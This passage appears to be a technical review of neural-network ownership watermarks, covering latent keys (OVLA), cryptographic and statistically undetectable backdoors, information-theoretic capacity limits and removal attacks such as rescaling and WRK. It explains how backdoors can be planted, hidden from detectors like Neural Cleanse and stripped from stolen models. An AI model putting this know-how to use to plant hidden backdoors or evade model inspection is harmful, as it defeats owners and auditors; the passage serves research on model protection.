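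They saw problems with both earlier families of watermark. A weight watermark constrains the parameters, which can reduce accuracy, and a thief who has the model file can prune, fine-tune or overwrite those parameters. An attacker can use any backdoor-removal method against a backdoor-based watermark, and one who can only send queries may also train a surrogate model on the answers and reconstruct the trigger from it. They therefore separated the network's normal behaviour from its behaviour during an ownership check.

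### Backdoors made by changing the weights

The idea of unlocking a backdoor by changing the weights came from research on sabotage. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to trained models' weights, called adversarial weight perturbations, that would add a backdoor.

The attacker trains the model to give a chosen label to images with the trigger and to keep its original answers to all other images. After each step of gradient descent, the attacker moves any weight that has strayed more than a fixed limit from its original value back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, the trigger was a black square of five by five pixels and the chosen label was "dog". These are the results for a 56-layer network that was 93.27 per cent accurate before the attack:

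| Limit on the change to each weight | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 89.34% | 75.39% |
| 0.005 | 91.95% | 99.92% |
| 0.01 | 92.23% | 99.99% |
| None | 92.89% | 99.99% |

With a limit of 0.005, the whole change was only 5.65 per cent as large as the weights themselves, measured by Euclidean distance.

Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022), in *Dormant Neural Trojans*, used the same kind of weight change to activate a backdoor. They trained a network and a key together so that the backdoor was inactive in the released network and became active when they added the key to the weights. This is awkward for sabotage, because the attacker has to alter the weights again after the victim has installed the model. It is much less awkward for an ownership check, because a judge has the suspect's file and can add anything to it.

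### Training one set of weights for two jobs

In OVLA the key comes first, and training adapts the network to it. The network has to do the following:

| Parameters | Ordinary images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| θ (released model) | Correct label | Correct label |
| θ + δ (unlocked model) | Correct label | Owner's label |

Each cell of the table becomes one term of the training loss. If all the terms for the released model have equal weight, the loss is

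$$\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f(x;\theta),C(x)\big)+\sum_{x\in D_T}\ell\big(f(x;\theta),C(x)\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f(x;\theta+\delta),C(x)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{x\in D_T}\ell\big(f(x;\theta+\delta),T_L(x)\big),$$

where D is the ordinary data, D_T the trigger set, C(x) the correct label, T_L(x) the owner's label and ℓ the usual classification loss. The sum over D_T with θ alone keeps the trigger from having any effect on the released model. The term with λ₁ keeps the unlocked model accurate, and the term with λ₂ plants the backdoor in it. Gradient descent changes θ and leaves δ fixed. Each pass has to run the ordinary images through the network twice, once with the key and once without, which roughly doubles the work.

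A toy neuron shows how a watermark can stay inactive until the owner changes the weights. Suppose an earlier part of the network produces t = 1 when the trigger is in the picture and t = 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs the larger of t + w − 1 and zero, and a positive output leads to the owner's label. In the released model, w is 0, so the neuron outputs 0 with or without the trigger. If the owner's key adds 1 to w, the output becomes t, which is positive only when the trigger is present. A trained network may not contain a neuron this simple, but the example shows how a watermark can require both the key and the trigger.

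In their experiments, Fu and Li put the key in a single layer and filled it with random numbers between 0 and 1. The trigger was a six-by-six patch of random pixels in the upper left corner, and the owner's label was class 0.

### The ownership check

The judge adds δ to the suspect model's parameters and checks two conditions:

$$\Pr_{x\in D}\left[\arg\max f(x;\theta+\delta)\neq C(x)\right]\le\epsilon_1, \qquad \Pr_{x\in D_T}\left[\arg\max f(x;\theta+\delta)\neq T_L(x)\right]\le\epsilon_2.$$

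The unlocked model must be accurate on ordinary images and give the owner's labels to the triggers. Fu and Li set both limits at 5 per cent.

Without the accuracy condition, a claimant could present a δ that ruins the network and makes it give every image the same label. The claimant must also show that the trusted authority issued the key. Users could do without a central authority if they agreed to use the same public one-way function to compute their keys from texts, since nobody could then work backwards from a convenient key to a text that produces it.

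"Latent" has a different meaning in research on image generators, where it refers to the latent space, a compressed representation of pictures. Many generators start from random noise in this space. *SemBind* (2026) uses "latent-based watermark" for schemes such as Tree-Ring, which put a pattern into that noise so that a detector can later recognise the picture. These schemes mark a generator's pictures without changing its weights, whereas OVLA marks the model.

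### What an inspector finds in the released model

A removal method can target a logo mark by reconstructing a small pattern or pruning a group of neurons. In a model with a latent mark, even an inspector who had the real trigger would see only correct answers. Unlearning would also achieve little, because it trains the model to classify triggered images correctly, which the released model already does.

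Experiments by Garg and colleagues suggest that if an inspector searched for the key instead of the trigger, the search would succeed on almost any trained model, watermarked or not. A successful search would therefore not show that the model had a watermark, and the δ it found would probably not be the owner's.

Fu and Li tested detection with Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small pattern that leads to one class. They compared one model of each kind:

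| | Latent mark | Unmarked | Ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, size of the pattern | 47.6 | 77.7 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, share of images it redirected | 99.92% | 99.91% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, size of the pattern | 31.9 | 71.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, share of images it redirected | 0.08% | 0.01% | 99.71% |

The program identified the ordinary backdoors and neither of the latent ones. But the CIFAR-10 comparison between the latent and unmarked models means little, because the patterns recovered from them did not work. Almost any network has some pattern that works if the pattern can be large enough, so the search, which ran for at most 50 passes, probably stopped too early. On MNIST the search succeeded and found a smaller pattern for the latent model than for the unmarked one. With only one model of each kind, we cannot tell whether that difference was a trace of the trigger or chance.

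The 2022 experiments on dormant backdoors give better evidence, because Fu and colleagues trained 50 clean MNIST networks and 50 with dormant backdoors. At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the clean networks. It flagged about 10 per cent of the backdoored ones and identified the right target class. The target class also had an average anomaly index of −1.00, whereas an ordinary class should average near zero. Dormant backdoors therefore seem to leave a faint trace in some networks, although inputs may be easy to push into the target class, the digit 5, in any model. The keys in those networks changed a single weight, so the result may not apply to OVLA's keys, which change a whole layer.

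Neither study tried the other detection method, which is to train a classifier on many marked and unmarked models. That method had worked on logo marks and several weight watermarks.

### Accuracy before and after unlocking

Fu and Li trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs called GTSRB, with the key in a different layer each time. These are the CIFAR-10 results on test images:

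| Layer with the key | Accuracy of the released model | Accuracy of the unlocked model | Trigger accuracy before unlocking | Trigger accuracy after unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked) | 78.67% | – | 10.88% | – |
| 1 | 80.85% | 67.63% | 10.48% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 79.99% | 70.70% | 8.95% | 100% |
| 3 | 78.43% | 74.22% | 10.06% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 81.63% | 80.51% | 9.97% | 100% |

Trigger accuracy rose from just under 10 per cent to 100 per cent on MNIST, and from less than 1 per cent to at least 99.93 per cent on GTSRB. The low figures are what a model would score by classifying the pictures correctly. About a tenth of the pictures in MNIST and CIFAR-10 belong to class 0, the owner's label, so a model that ignores the trigger gives that label to about a tenth of the triggered pictures.

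The released models were about as accurate as the unmarked ones. The unlocked CIFAR-10 model was much less accurate when the key was in an early layer, probably because every later layer then receives disturbed inputs. The key's values are also large compared with typical trained weights, so the altered layer consists mostly of the key.

All the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models passed verification after fine-tuning, although the rule's 5 per cent error limit would have rejected them all on the test images. Even the best unlocked CIFAR-10 model mislabelled 19 per cent of those images, and the best GTSRB model mislabelled 7.5 per cent. Fu and Li introduce D as the original training data, and the rule makes sense if the judge uses training images, because a network can label nearly all of them correctly and still make many mistakes on new ones.

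Another possible reading comes from the 2022 paper, in which Fu and colleagues asked only that the unlocked model be about as accurate as the released one. With a five-point allowance on test images, the CIFAR-10 keys in layers 3 and 4 would pass, but those in layers 1 and 2, which lowered accuracy by 13 and 9 points, would fail. The published rule therefore depends on training images, and an owner who uses it has to show some of them to the judge.

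### Pruning, fine-tuning and a change of scale

Fu and Li pruned the last convolutional layer of a marked CIFAR-10 network. After they removed 95 per cent of the layer's neurons, the released model had lost almost no accuracy, while a model with an ordinary backdoor mark had fallen to 55 per cent accuracy. The latent mark still passed the check after they removed 97 per cent. This is a mild test, because a layer that can lose so many neurons without harm was contributing little. Pruning was also the weakest of the common attacks against older trigger marks.

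They then fine-tuned nine marked models for 100 epochs on 20 per cent of the training data. Eight still passed, while the ninth, an MNIST model, failed at epoch 91. For the MNIST model with its key in the first layer, the unlocked version's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 97.0 to 92.18 per cent, while its trigger accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Fine-tuning trains θ to classify ordinary images but does nothing to keep θ + δ accurate, so the accuracy condition is likely to fail before the trigger condition.

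The OVLA experiments used a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0002, a fifth of the rate used to train the models. Adi and colleagues also used a low rate when they reported that their watermarks survived fine-tuning, and higher rates later erased those watermarks. Nobody has published a test of OVLA at higher rates. The experiments also didn't include Lukas and colleagues' weight shifting or the attack that combines copying with shrinking the weights.

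A thief may be able to disable the watermark without training the model. The key is a list of fixed numbers to add to the weights at fixed positions, so it is vulnerable to the reordering and rescaling that Yan, Pan and colleagues used against weight watermarks.

Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 through a weight of 0.2 and passes its output on through a weight of 1, so it contributes 0.2 to the next layer. Adding a key of 0.6 to the incoming weight raises the contribution to 0.8. If a thief multiplies the original incoming weight by 100 and divides the outgoing weight by 100, the contribution is still 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and the released model works as before. Adding the key now gives 20.6 × 0.01 = 0.206, so it changes the contribution by only 0.006 instead of 0.6.

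If the thief rescales the whole layer this way, the key has almost no effect and the trigger stays dormant. The rescaling requires no data or training and does not reduce accuracy. As with weight watermarks, an owner could undo it by comparing the copy with the original, but a close match would itself be strong evidence of copying.

### The performance guarantee

Fu and Li support the scheme with three theorems. One extends the classical result that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its input, so that it also covers changes in the weights. For any continuous function g(x, δ), there are parameters θ for which f(x; θ + δ) stays within a chosen distance of g. An owner can pick a g that classifies normally when the key is zero and has a backdoor when the key is δ, so a network with both behaviours exists.

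The proof turns the key into an extra input. If a neuron always outputs 1, adding δ to its outgoing weight adds δ to the next neuron's input. The later layers can then respond to δ just as they respond to x. The toy neuron described earlier works the same way.

The result that Fu and Li call a performance guarantee shows only that suitable parameters exist. It does not limit the size of the network or show that gradient descent will find those parameters. Training did not find them for the CIFAR-10 network with a key in its first layer, which had an unlocked accuracy of 67.63 per cent. The theorem also requires more than four hidden layers and a key near the middle of the network, so it does not cover the MNIST network, which had three layers in all.

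### "Immunity" to copying

Another theorem concerns surrogate models. Given a marked model with parameters θ and any ε above zero, it establishes that some other parameters θ′ satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\in D}\left[f(x;\theta)\neq f(x;\theta')\right]\le\epsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\in D_T}\left[f(x;\theta+\delta)=f(x;\theta'+\delta)\right]\le\frac{1}{c}+\epsilon,$$

where f stands for the predicted label. The two models agree on nearly all ordinary images, but once unlocked they rarely agree on the triggers.

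The main text of the paper has 1/ε where the appendix has 1/c. The 1/ε must be a mistake, because with ε = 0.01 it would make the limit on the probability 100.01. The appendix does not define c. If c is the number of classes, 1/c is the rate at which random labels would agree, and with ten classes and the same ε the limit is 0.11.

Fu and Li conclude that OVLA is immune to surrogate model attacks, by which they mean attacks that copy the model to discover the watermark. An attacker cannot reliably work out the trigger response from the model's ordinary answers, because those answers do not determine what the unlocked model does.

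An owner usually worries instead about whether they can still trace a copy. By the theorem, models that agree on ordinary images can disagree once unlocked, so a thief's copy need not respond to the owner's key. In practice there is no reason why it should, because the thief trains the copy from random weights on answers that contain no trace of the trigger. If the copy has a different architecture, δ will not even have the right size. Some older marks do better. Entangled marks survived copying into the same architecture because the original model's answers conveyed part of the backdoor. A latent mark suppresses that signal, so copying removes it.

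### Embedding a second key

The remaining theorem is about a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model to respond to their own key. According to the theorem, if δ is large and changes most of the weights, θ + δ resembles a random starting point, so embedding the key takes as much effort as training from scratch.

The argument is loose. The proof treats δ as random and averaging zero, but the keys in the experiments averaged 0.5. The keys also changed only one layer, so the other layers at θ + δ kept their trained weights. A thief who starts there has a considerable advantage over someone who starts with random weights. Fu and Li did not test how long embedding a second key would take.

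### Finding a false key

A dishonest claimant might look for a key that already fits the model, without altering the model. Fu and Li tried 100 random keys on a model for each dataset, and every one failed the check. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent. More importantly, a serious claimant would not guess at random. Garg and colleagues had already shown how to calculate a small change that gives a finished CIFAR-10 model a backdoor and lowers its accuracy by about one point. Such a change could well pass the check, which has limits of 5 per cent measured on training images.

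Research on a related scheme shows why optimised forgeries matter. OVLA's key adapts the idea of a "passport", which Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) proposed for a network's normalisation layers in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*. The network works properly only with a valid passport. They tested random and reverse-engineered false passports, and both made the network less accurate. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, later trained a small extra block of network placed ahead of the passport parameters. With less than 10 per cent of the training data, they forged several passports that performed within 2 per cent of the real one. They add that the attack extends easily to other watermark schemes.

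OVLA addresses this through registration. A claimant can calculate a δ that fits but cannot make the authority issue it, so they can only submit one text after another and hope for a suitable key. Random guesses are the right test of that strategy, but 100 are too few. Large keys also help, because a large random change to a layer ruins a model that was not trained to tolerate it, so the model fails the accuracy condition.

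The registration procedure fixes the key but still lets the claimant choose the triggers afterwards. A thief could register any key, rescale the stolen model until that key has almost no effect, and search for a pattern large enough to send most images to one class. The rescaled copy would then satisfy both conditions. The judge could catch this by also testing the triggers without the key, since a real latent mark should not respond. The published rule does not include that test. The authority could also record a dated commitment to the triggers, as Adi and colleagues did for theirs.

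No independent group appears to have tested OVLA since 2023 or published an attack designed for it. The evidence for it comes from its designers' experiments on small networks. Their unmarked CIFAR-10 model was 78.67 per cent accurate, while other watermarking studies routinely used models above 90 per cent. Even a latent watermark that works is of no use until the owner obtains the suspect model's weights.

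### Can a mark be hidden from someone who has the weights?

Fu and Li showed that one detection program missed their marks, whereas cryptographers ask for a proof that no practical program could find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly tell it from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if the same holds for someone who has all the weights.

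The construction for black-box undetectability uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the output. Someone with the full description of the model can see the checker, because the construction does not hide it, but cannot feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor.

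The white-box construction applies to a much simpler model, a network with one hidden layer that sorts inputs into two classes:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The trainer normally draws the numbers in each g_i at random and trains only the w_i. A dishonest trainer draws the g_i so that, for a secret vector k, every ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum and the answer change sign too. For example, if the value in brackets is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If k adds 3.5, the value becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81.

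Distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems on which some modern cryptography relies. A hidden mark is therefore possible in principle, but this one has serious drawbacks for an owner. Anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get k, so a single demonstration reveals the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that a person without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better, so being able to produce the effect is poor evidence of ownership.

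### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function and does not change when fine-tuned by gradient descent, whatever the loss. The new network is one layer deeper and larger by only a constant factor.

The method builds error correction into the network, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. For example, a network might store a value three times and use the median. If all three copies are 1 and one of them becomes 1.1, the median is still 1. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so every entry is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

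This protects only against gradient descent, so it is not the permanent watermark that owners want. A thief who adds a little noise to all the weights changes all three copies at once, which moves the median. A network that does not change at all during fine-tuning would also make a thief suspicious. The proof covers the signature backdoor, whose checker a thief can find and cut out. Goldwasser and colleagues left open to what extent their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to last in the same way.

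### Signatures as watermarks

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra turned the signature backdoor into an ownership mark in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They used 100 handwritten digits as triggers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and computed each label from the image and a secret key. An auditor submits the triggers with the owner's signatures, and the checker returns the assigned labels. Trigger accuracy was 100 per cent with valid signatures. Without them it was 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, about chance level. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy did not change because the checker is a separate component.

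Ngo and colleagues also prove that the mark survives any modification of the classifier, provided the thief leaves the checker in place. But in their scenario, the thief has stolen the model through malware or with an insider's help, and so can run the classifier without the checker. Their proofs cover an adversary who can only query the model, and they leave the white-box case for later work. They acknowledge that the mark does not protect against distillation either, and suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate.

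### What ordinary trigger training cannot hide

A signature checker is a separate component. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an owner cannot teach a network an equally secret rule through its training data if the rule enters training only through the labels and the training inputs are of the same kind as those on which the backdoor later has to work.

If a training procedure can install the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, anyone else with 10,000 such examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule too hard to learn from examples would prevent this, but for the same reason the owner could not train it into the model.

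Kaneko tested this with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models learned it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret multipliers, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

The result applies to a defender who has labelled examples of the triggers. A thief normally has none, but may get some if an ownership check becomes public. The theorem does not cover OVLA, because OVLA's secret enters training through δ as well as through the labels. A latent mark could therefore be hard to reconstruct, but nobody has proved that it is.

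### Hidden marks in deeper networks

The white-box construction of 2022 was limited to networks with one hidden layer. Several recent papers try to extend such backdoors to modern networks, including *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). In the second paper, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues add a faint signal to a few columns of weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier, then cover it with random noise. Finding the signal is then at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem for which no fast method is known.

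On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked on more than 93 per cent of triggered images, and the classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy. Three detection programs, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some networks but not in others, although the proof of secrecy applied to all of them. A thief can fine-tune a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend that defenders likewise concentrate on methods that neutralise backdoors without finding them first.

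Bogdanov and colleagues propose their construction as a possible proof of ownership. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that has fewer rows than columns and stays fixed during training. The owner generates this table together with a secret list of whole numbers z, chosen so that every row multiplied by z gives almost zero, so adding z to any input hardly changes the output. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, so that nobody can find a similar effect in them.

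To check the mark, a verifier runs the model on an input of all zeros and on z, and tests whether the outputs are unusually close. Unlike OVLA, this takes two queries and no access to the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find an input that passes, even with full access to the model. If the table has many more columns than rows, marked and unmarked models are so similar statistically that no method can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power.

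The network must have this special design, and the service must return detailed numerical outputs, because two inputs often share a label by coincidence. The theorem also covers only detection and forgery, not removal. For example, the row (0.5, −1.2, 0.7) multiplied by z = (1, 1, 1) gives exactly zero, but if a thief changes 0.5 to 0.51, the result is 0.01. A real table has many more rows and columns, but small random changes to its entries have the same effect, and the thief can make them without knowing z. Whether the mark survives depends on how close the verifier requires the two outputs to be, and on how much noise the thief can add before the model becomes less accurate.

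## 2024 to 2026: how much ownership evidence a predicted label can carry

An owner who checks a suspect model through an online service may see only one predicted label per query. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a label carries too little information to serve both the model's ordinary task and as evidence of ownership. A 2026 revision of the paper adds new measurements and a scheme that uses more than the label.

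### Measuring evidence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a label takes each value with probability p, its uncertainty is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which for ten equally likely labels is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B:

$$I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A).$$

It is zero if A and B are independent, and equals H(B) if A settles B completely.

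Let S(x) be the model's representation of an input x, such as the activations of a late layer. Let X be an ordinary input with correct label Y, and X_w a trigger with the owner's label Y_w. Hu and colleagues show that training on ordinary images and triggers together raises a lower bound on I(S(X);Y) + λI(S(X_w);Y_w), where I is mutual information and λ is the weight of the triggers in the loss. The average classification loss is never smaller than H(Y | S), the uncertainty about the label that remains once S is known, so lowering the loss raises the minimum amount of information that S must contain about the label.

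A thief wants to reduce the second quantity without giving up the first:

$$\min_S \; I(S(X_w);Y_w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(S(X);Y) \ge \gamma\, I(X;Y),$$

with γ slightly below 1. This sets the thief a harder task than they really face. Suppose they alter a marked model so that it answers "dog" wherever the owner planted "cat", and "cat" wherever the owner planted "dog". The model now fails the owner's test on those triggers, but its answers reveal as much about the secret labels as before to anyone who knows about the swap. Mutual information allows for every possible way of reading the mark, while an ownership test uses only one.

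### Triggers that never occur in ordinary data

The first main result applies when triggers do not overlap with ordinary inputs, for example when the triggers are abstract images and the ordinary inputs are photographs. There is then a representation that is as informative as possible about the task and contains no information about the trigger labels.

The proof takes a few lines. Start with any representation s that is optimal for the task, and define

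$$S(x) = \begin{cases} s(x) & \text{if } x \text{ can occur as an ordinary input} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs keep their old representation, so I(S(X);Y) is still at its maximum. Every trigger now has the representation 0, and a constant has no mutual information with any variable, so I(S(X_w);Y_w) = 0.

This proves only that a clean model exists. It doesn't show how a thief could find it, and it puts no upper limit on the data or computing they would need.

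Hu and colleagues use the result to explain why older marks are fragile and why recent designs choose triggers that resemble the ordinary data. But the result also applies to many of those recent designs. A deer with a white square pasted on it does not occur in ordinary photographs either, so the same construction erases an entangled mark. If entangled marks last longer, the reason must be how gradient descent changes the network.

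*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same separation. It argues that fine-tuning on ordinary images changes the model's behaviour near those images but not the labels it gives to distant triggers. Its triggers are a chain of noise images. The owner applies a one-way hash function to a secret key to get the first image, then to that image to get the next, and so on. The labels come from the owner's digital signature. A forger can optimise an image until the model gives the label they want, but the optimised image will no longer fit into a chain.

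In tests by Choi and colleagues, both the chained triggers and Adi and colleagues' abstract images survived all four kinds of fine-tuning. In tests by Hu and colleagues, abstract images usually failed after fine-tuning modelled on REFIT, a high-learning-rate attack. The different test settings probably explain the disagreement better than either theory does. Choi and colleagues concede that their scheme does not withstand transfer learning or distillation.

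Their threshold for proving ownership is also low and needs correcting. When they fed ten million noise images to a CIFAR-10 model, it gave 99.62 per cent of them the same label and never used five of the ten labels. The number of chance matches therefore depends almost entirely on how often that label occurs in the owner's signature. They assume that it occurs ten times in 100 and calculate that 14 matches are enough to prove ownership. But about one in eight random lists of 100 labels contains a given label 14 or more times. An owner with such a list could "prove" ownership of an unmarked model, so the threshold must be calculated from the actual signature.

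### The limit on one label

The second main result limits how much a predicted label Ŷ can reveal about the owner's label Y_w when the trigger also has a correct label, Y_sem. With C classes,

$$\begin{aligned} I(\hat Y;Y_w \mid Y_{sem}) &= H(\hat Y \mid Y_{sem}) - H(\hat Y \mid Y_{sem},Y_w) \\ &\le H(\hat Y \mid Y_{sem}) \\ &= H(\hat Y) - I(\hat Y;Y_{sem}) \\ &\le \log C - I(\hat Y;Y_{sem}). \end{aligned}$$

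The second line drops a nonnegative term, and the last follows because a label with C possible values has at most log C bits of uncertainty.

Take ten equally common classes and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The uncertainty about its answer, given the correct label, is

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{9} \approx 0.44 \text{ bits.}$$

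The task takes up 2.88 of the 3.32 bits and leaves about 0.44 for the watermark. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the space left for the watermark approaches zero. Hu and colleagues call this a "capacity crisis".

The bound applies only to the triggers, because it is averaged over them. A model can be 95 per cent accurate on customers' photographs and wrong about every trigger. Its answers on the triggers then contain little information about the correct labels, so the owner can use nearly all 3.32 bits. The conflict arises if the model must also classify the triggers correctly, or if it extends the planted errors to similar photographs. Whether a network extends the errors in this way has to be tested experimentally.

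The owner can collect strong evidence over many queries even if each query has a small capacity. Suppose the owner picks five of 100 trigger photographs at random, assigns each of the five a random wrong label, and trains the model to make those five errors and no others. There are about 75 million ways to choose the photographs and 59,049 ways to choose their labels, or 4.4 trillion combinations. A model that reproduces the whole pattern is almost certainly a copy, even though it labels 95 per cent of the triggers correctly.

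The bound is also uninformative about marks in which every trigger has the same label. Y_w then never varies, so its mutual information with the model's answers is zero however well the mark works. Entangled marks use a single label, as does MEA-Defender, the scheme that lost the most accuracy in the experiments.

### What robustness cost on CIFAR-10

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a watermark designed to survive copying even when the thief uses a different network design. Each trigger combines two ordinary pictures, for example part of an aeroplane pasted onto a car, and is labelled "bird". A thief copying the model will query it with aeroplanes and cars, so the queries contain all the visual features of the triggers.

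The training loss adds three terms to the usual one. The first pulls the model's outputs for the triggers towards its outputs for aeroplanes and for cars. The second requires the model to label the triggers "bird". The third teaches it to label other combinations of the two classes as either aeroplane or car, so that a thief cannot easily activate the watermark by accident. The first two terms conflict, because an output cannot resemble a confident "aeroplane" and still favour "bird", so an algorithm rebalances the terms during training. The model could also reduce the conflict by becoming less confident about ordinary aeroplanes and cars, which may explain part of the accuracy it loses.

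In their own tests, the mark survived three ways of copying a CIFAR-10 model. The copies gave the owner's label to between 84.4 and 97.9 per cent of the triggers, well above the detection threshold of 30 per cent. When the copy had a different architecture from the original, the share was usually between 55 and 76 per cent. But the marked model was only 81.82 per cent accurate. A marked ResNet-18 reached 83.57 per cent, while unmarked ones usually exceed 93 per cent.

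Hu and colleagues compared this scheme with older ones on ResNet-18. They set each detection threshold so that one of 20 unmarked models would pass as marked, then counted how many of 20 attacked models still passed. The attacker had a fifth of the training data. An unmarked CIFAR-10 model was 94.6 per cent accurate.

| Mark | Accuracy of the marked model | Detected after fine-tuning | After distillation | After fine-pruning | After ANP |
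|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 94.1% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| Logo | 94.2% | 5% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Entangled | 91.5% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A detection rate of 5 per cent is no better than the false-alarm rate, so fine-tuning removed the logo completely. The first two columns of attacks show the trade-off, as the marks that reduced accuracy most survived best. The other two columns do not fit it. Every mark withstood fine-pruning almost perfectly, although pruning should easily remove triggers that use dedicated neurons. ANP, which perturbs the weights to find sensitive neurons, erased the mark that reduced accuracy most and left the abstract images almost untouched. Small differences mean little with 20 models per test, but these differences are large.

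The researchers also tested their bound more directly, using 250 rotated CIFAR-10 images from one class as triggers. Some models learned a single wrong label for all of them, and others learned a random label for each.

| Trigger labels | Accuracy (unmarked: 93.83%) | Trigger accuracy | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong label | 82.52% | 95.47% | 10.13% | 46.53% |
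| Random labels | 91.55% | 92.27% | 16.13% | 13.07% |

The single wrong label lowered accuracy by 11.31 points. Each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, so misclassifying one whole class would lower accuracy by at most ten points. The damage must have spread to other classes. The bound doesn't predict this large drop, because a constant label transmits no information.

Random labels took far fewer resources but did not last. After fine-tuning, the models matched about 40 of the 250 labels, compared with 25 expected by chance. An unmarked model would match that many about once in 500 attempts, so a little evidence remained. The 33 matches after distillation were close to worthless as evidence, since an unmarked model would match that many about once in 16 attempts. However, distillation also reduced the models' accuracy to 85.32 per cent.

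Test accuracy may understate how much a robust mark harms a model. Zhu, Liang and colleagues argue in *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) that planted errors create shortcuts, making a marked model easier to fool with small input changes than an unmarked one. They attribute the durability of recent marks to the damage that watermark training does to the boundaries between classes. Their own method uses an image generator to produce pictures that ordinary models get wrong, and the owner trains the model to label them correctly. This leaves no planted error to exploit, but the owner must then rule out the possibility that an honest competitor built a better model.

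### Copying the model, then cleaning the copy

A thief who copies a model by querying it has full access to the copy's weights, so they can then use any white-box removal method on it. Lv and colleagues tested their own scheme against this sequence. After copying and fine-tuning, 81.05 per cent of the triggers still worked, and after copying and pruning, 69.68 per cent did. Neural Cleanse detected none of the marks.

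In *Class-feature Watermark* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues argued that these removal methods were poorly suited to marks that share features with the task, and they designed one called WRK for such marks. A typical trigger is an ordinary picture with something added and a new label, so the model must have learned a boundary between the plain picture and the altered one. With WRK, a thief can disturb that boundary without knowing what the owner added.

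First, the thief computes a large change to each of some ordinary pictures that pushes the model towards an error, and gives the changed pictures random labels. They fine-tune the model on these together with correctly labelled pictures. They also reset the output layer and add a penalty that keeps it from returning to its old weights:

$$L + \alpha\,\langle \theta_L, \theta_L^{ini}\rangle,$$

where θ_L is the output layer's current weights, θ_L^ini its original weights, and α the strength of the penalty. The product is large when the two point in the same direction.

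With 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data, applied directly to the marked models, WRK had these effects:

| Mark | Accuracy before and after | Trigger accuracy before and after | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 91.98%, 91.44% | 99.88%, 8.75% | 17.53% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93%, 85.46% | 96.50%, 7.64% | 0.96% |

Both marks would fail their owners' usual tests, with a loss of about half a point of accuracy. Earlier methods could already remove each mark, but none of the eight tested worked on all the marks in the comparison.

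Xiao and colleagues report that WRK brought every mark below the level of unmarked models, but their figures for MEA-Defender contradict this. An owner who tested 1,000 triggers would get about 76 matches from the cleaned model and ten from an unmarked one. That difference is far larger than the variation they found among unmarked models, so an owner who set a threshold from those models could still detect the copy.

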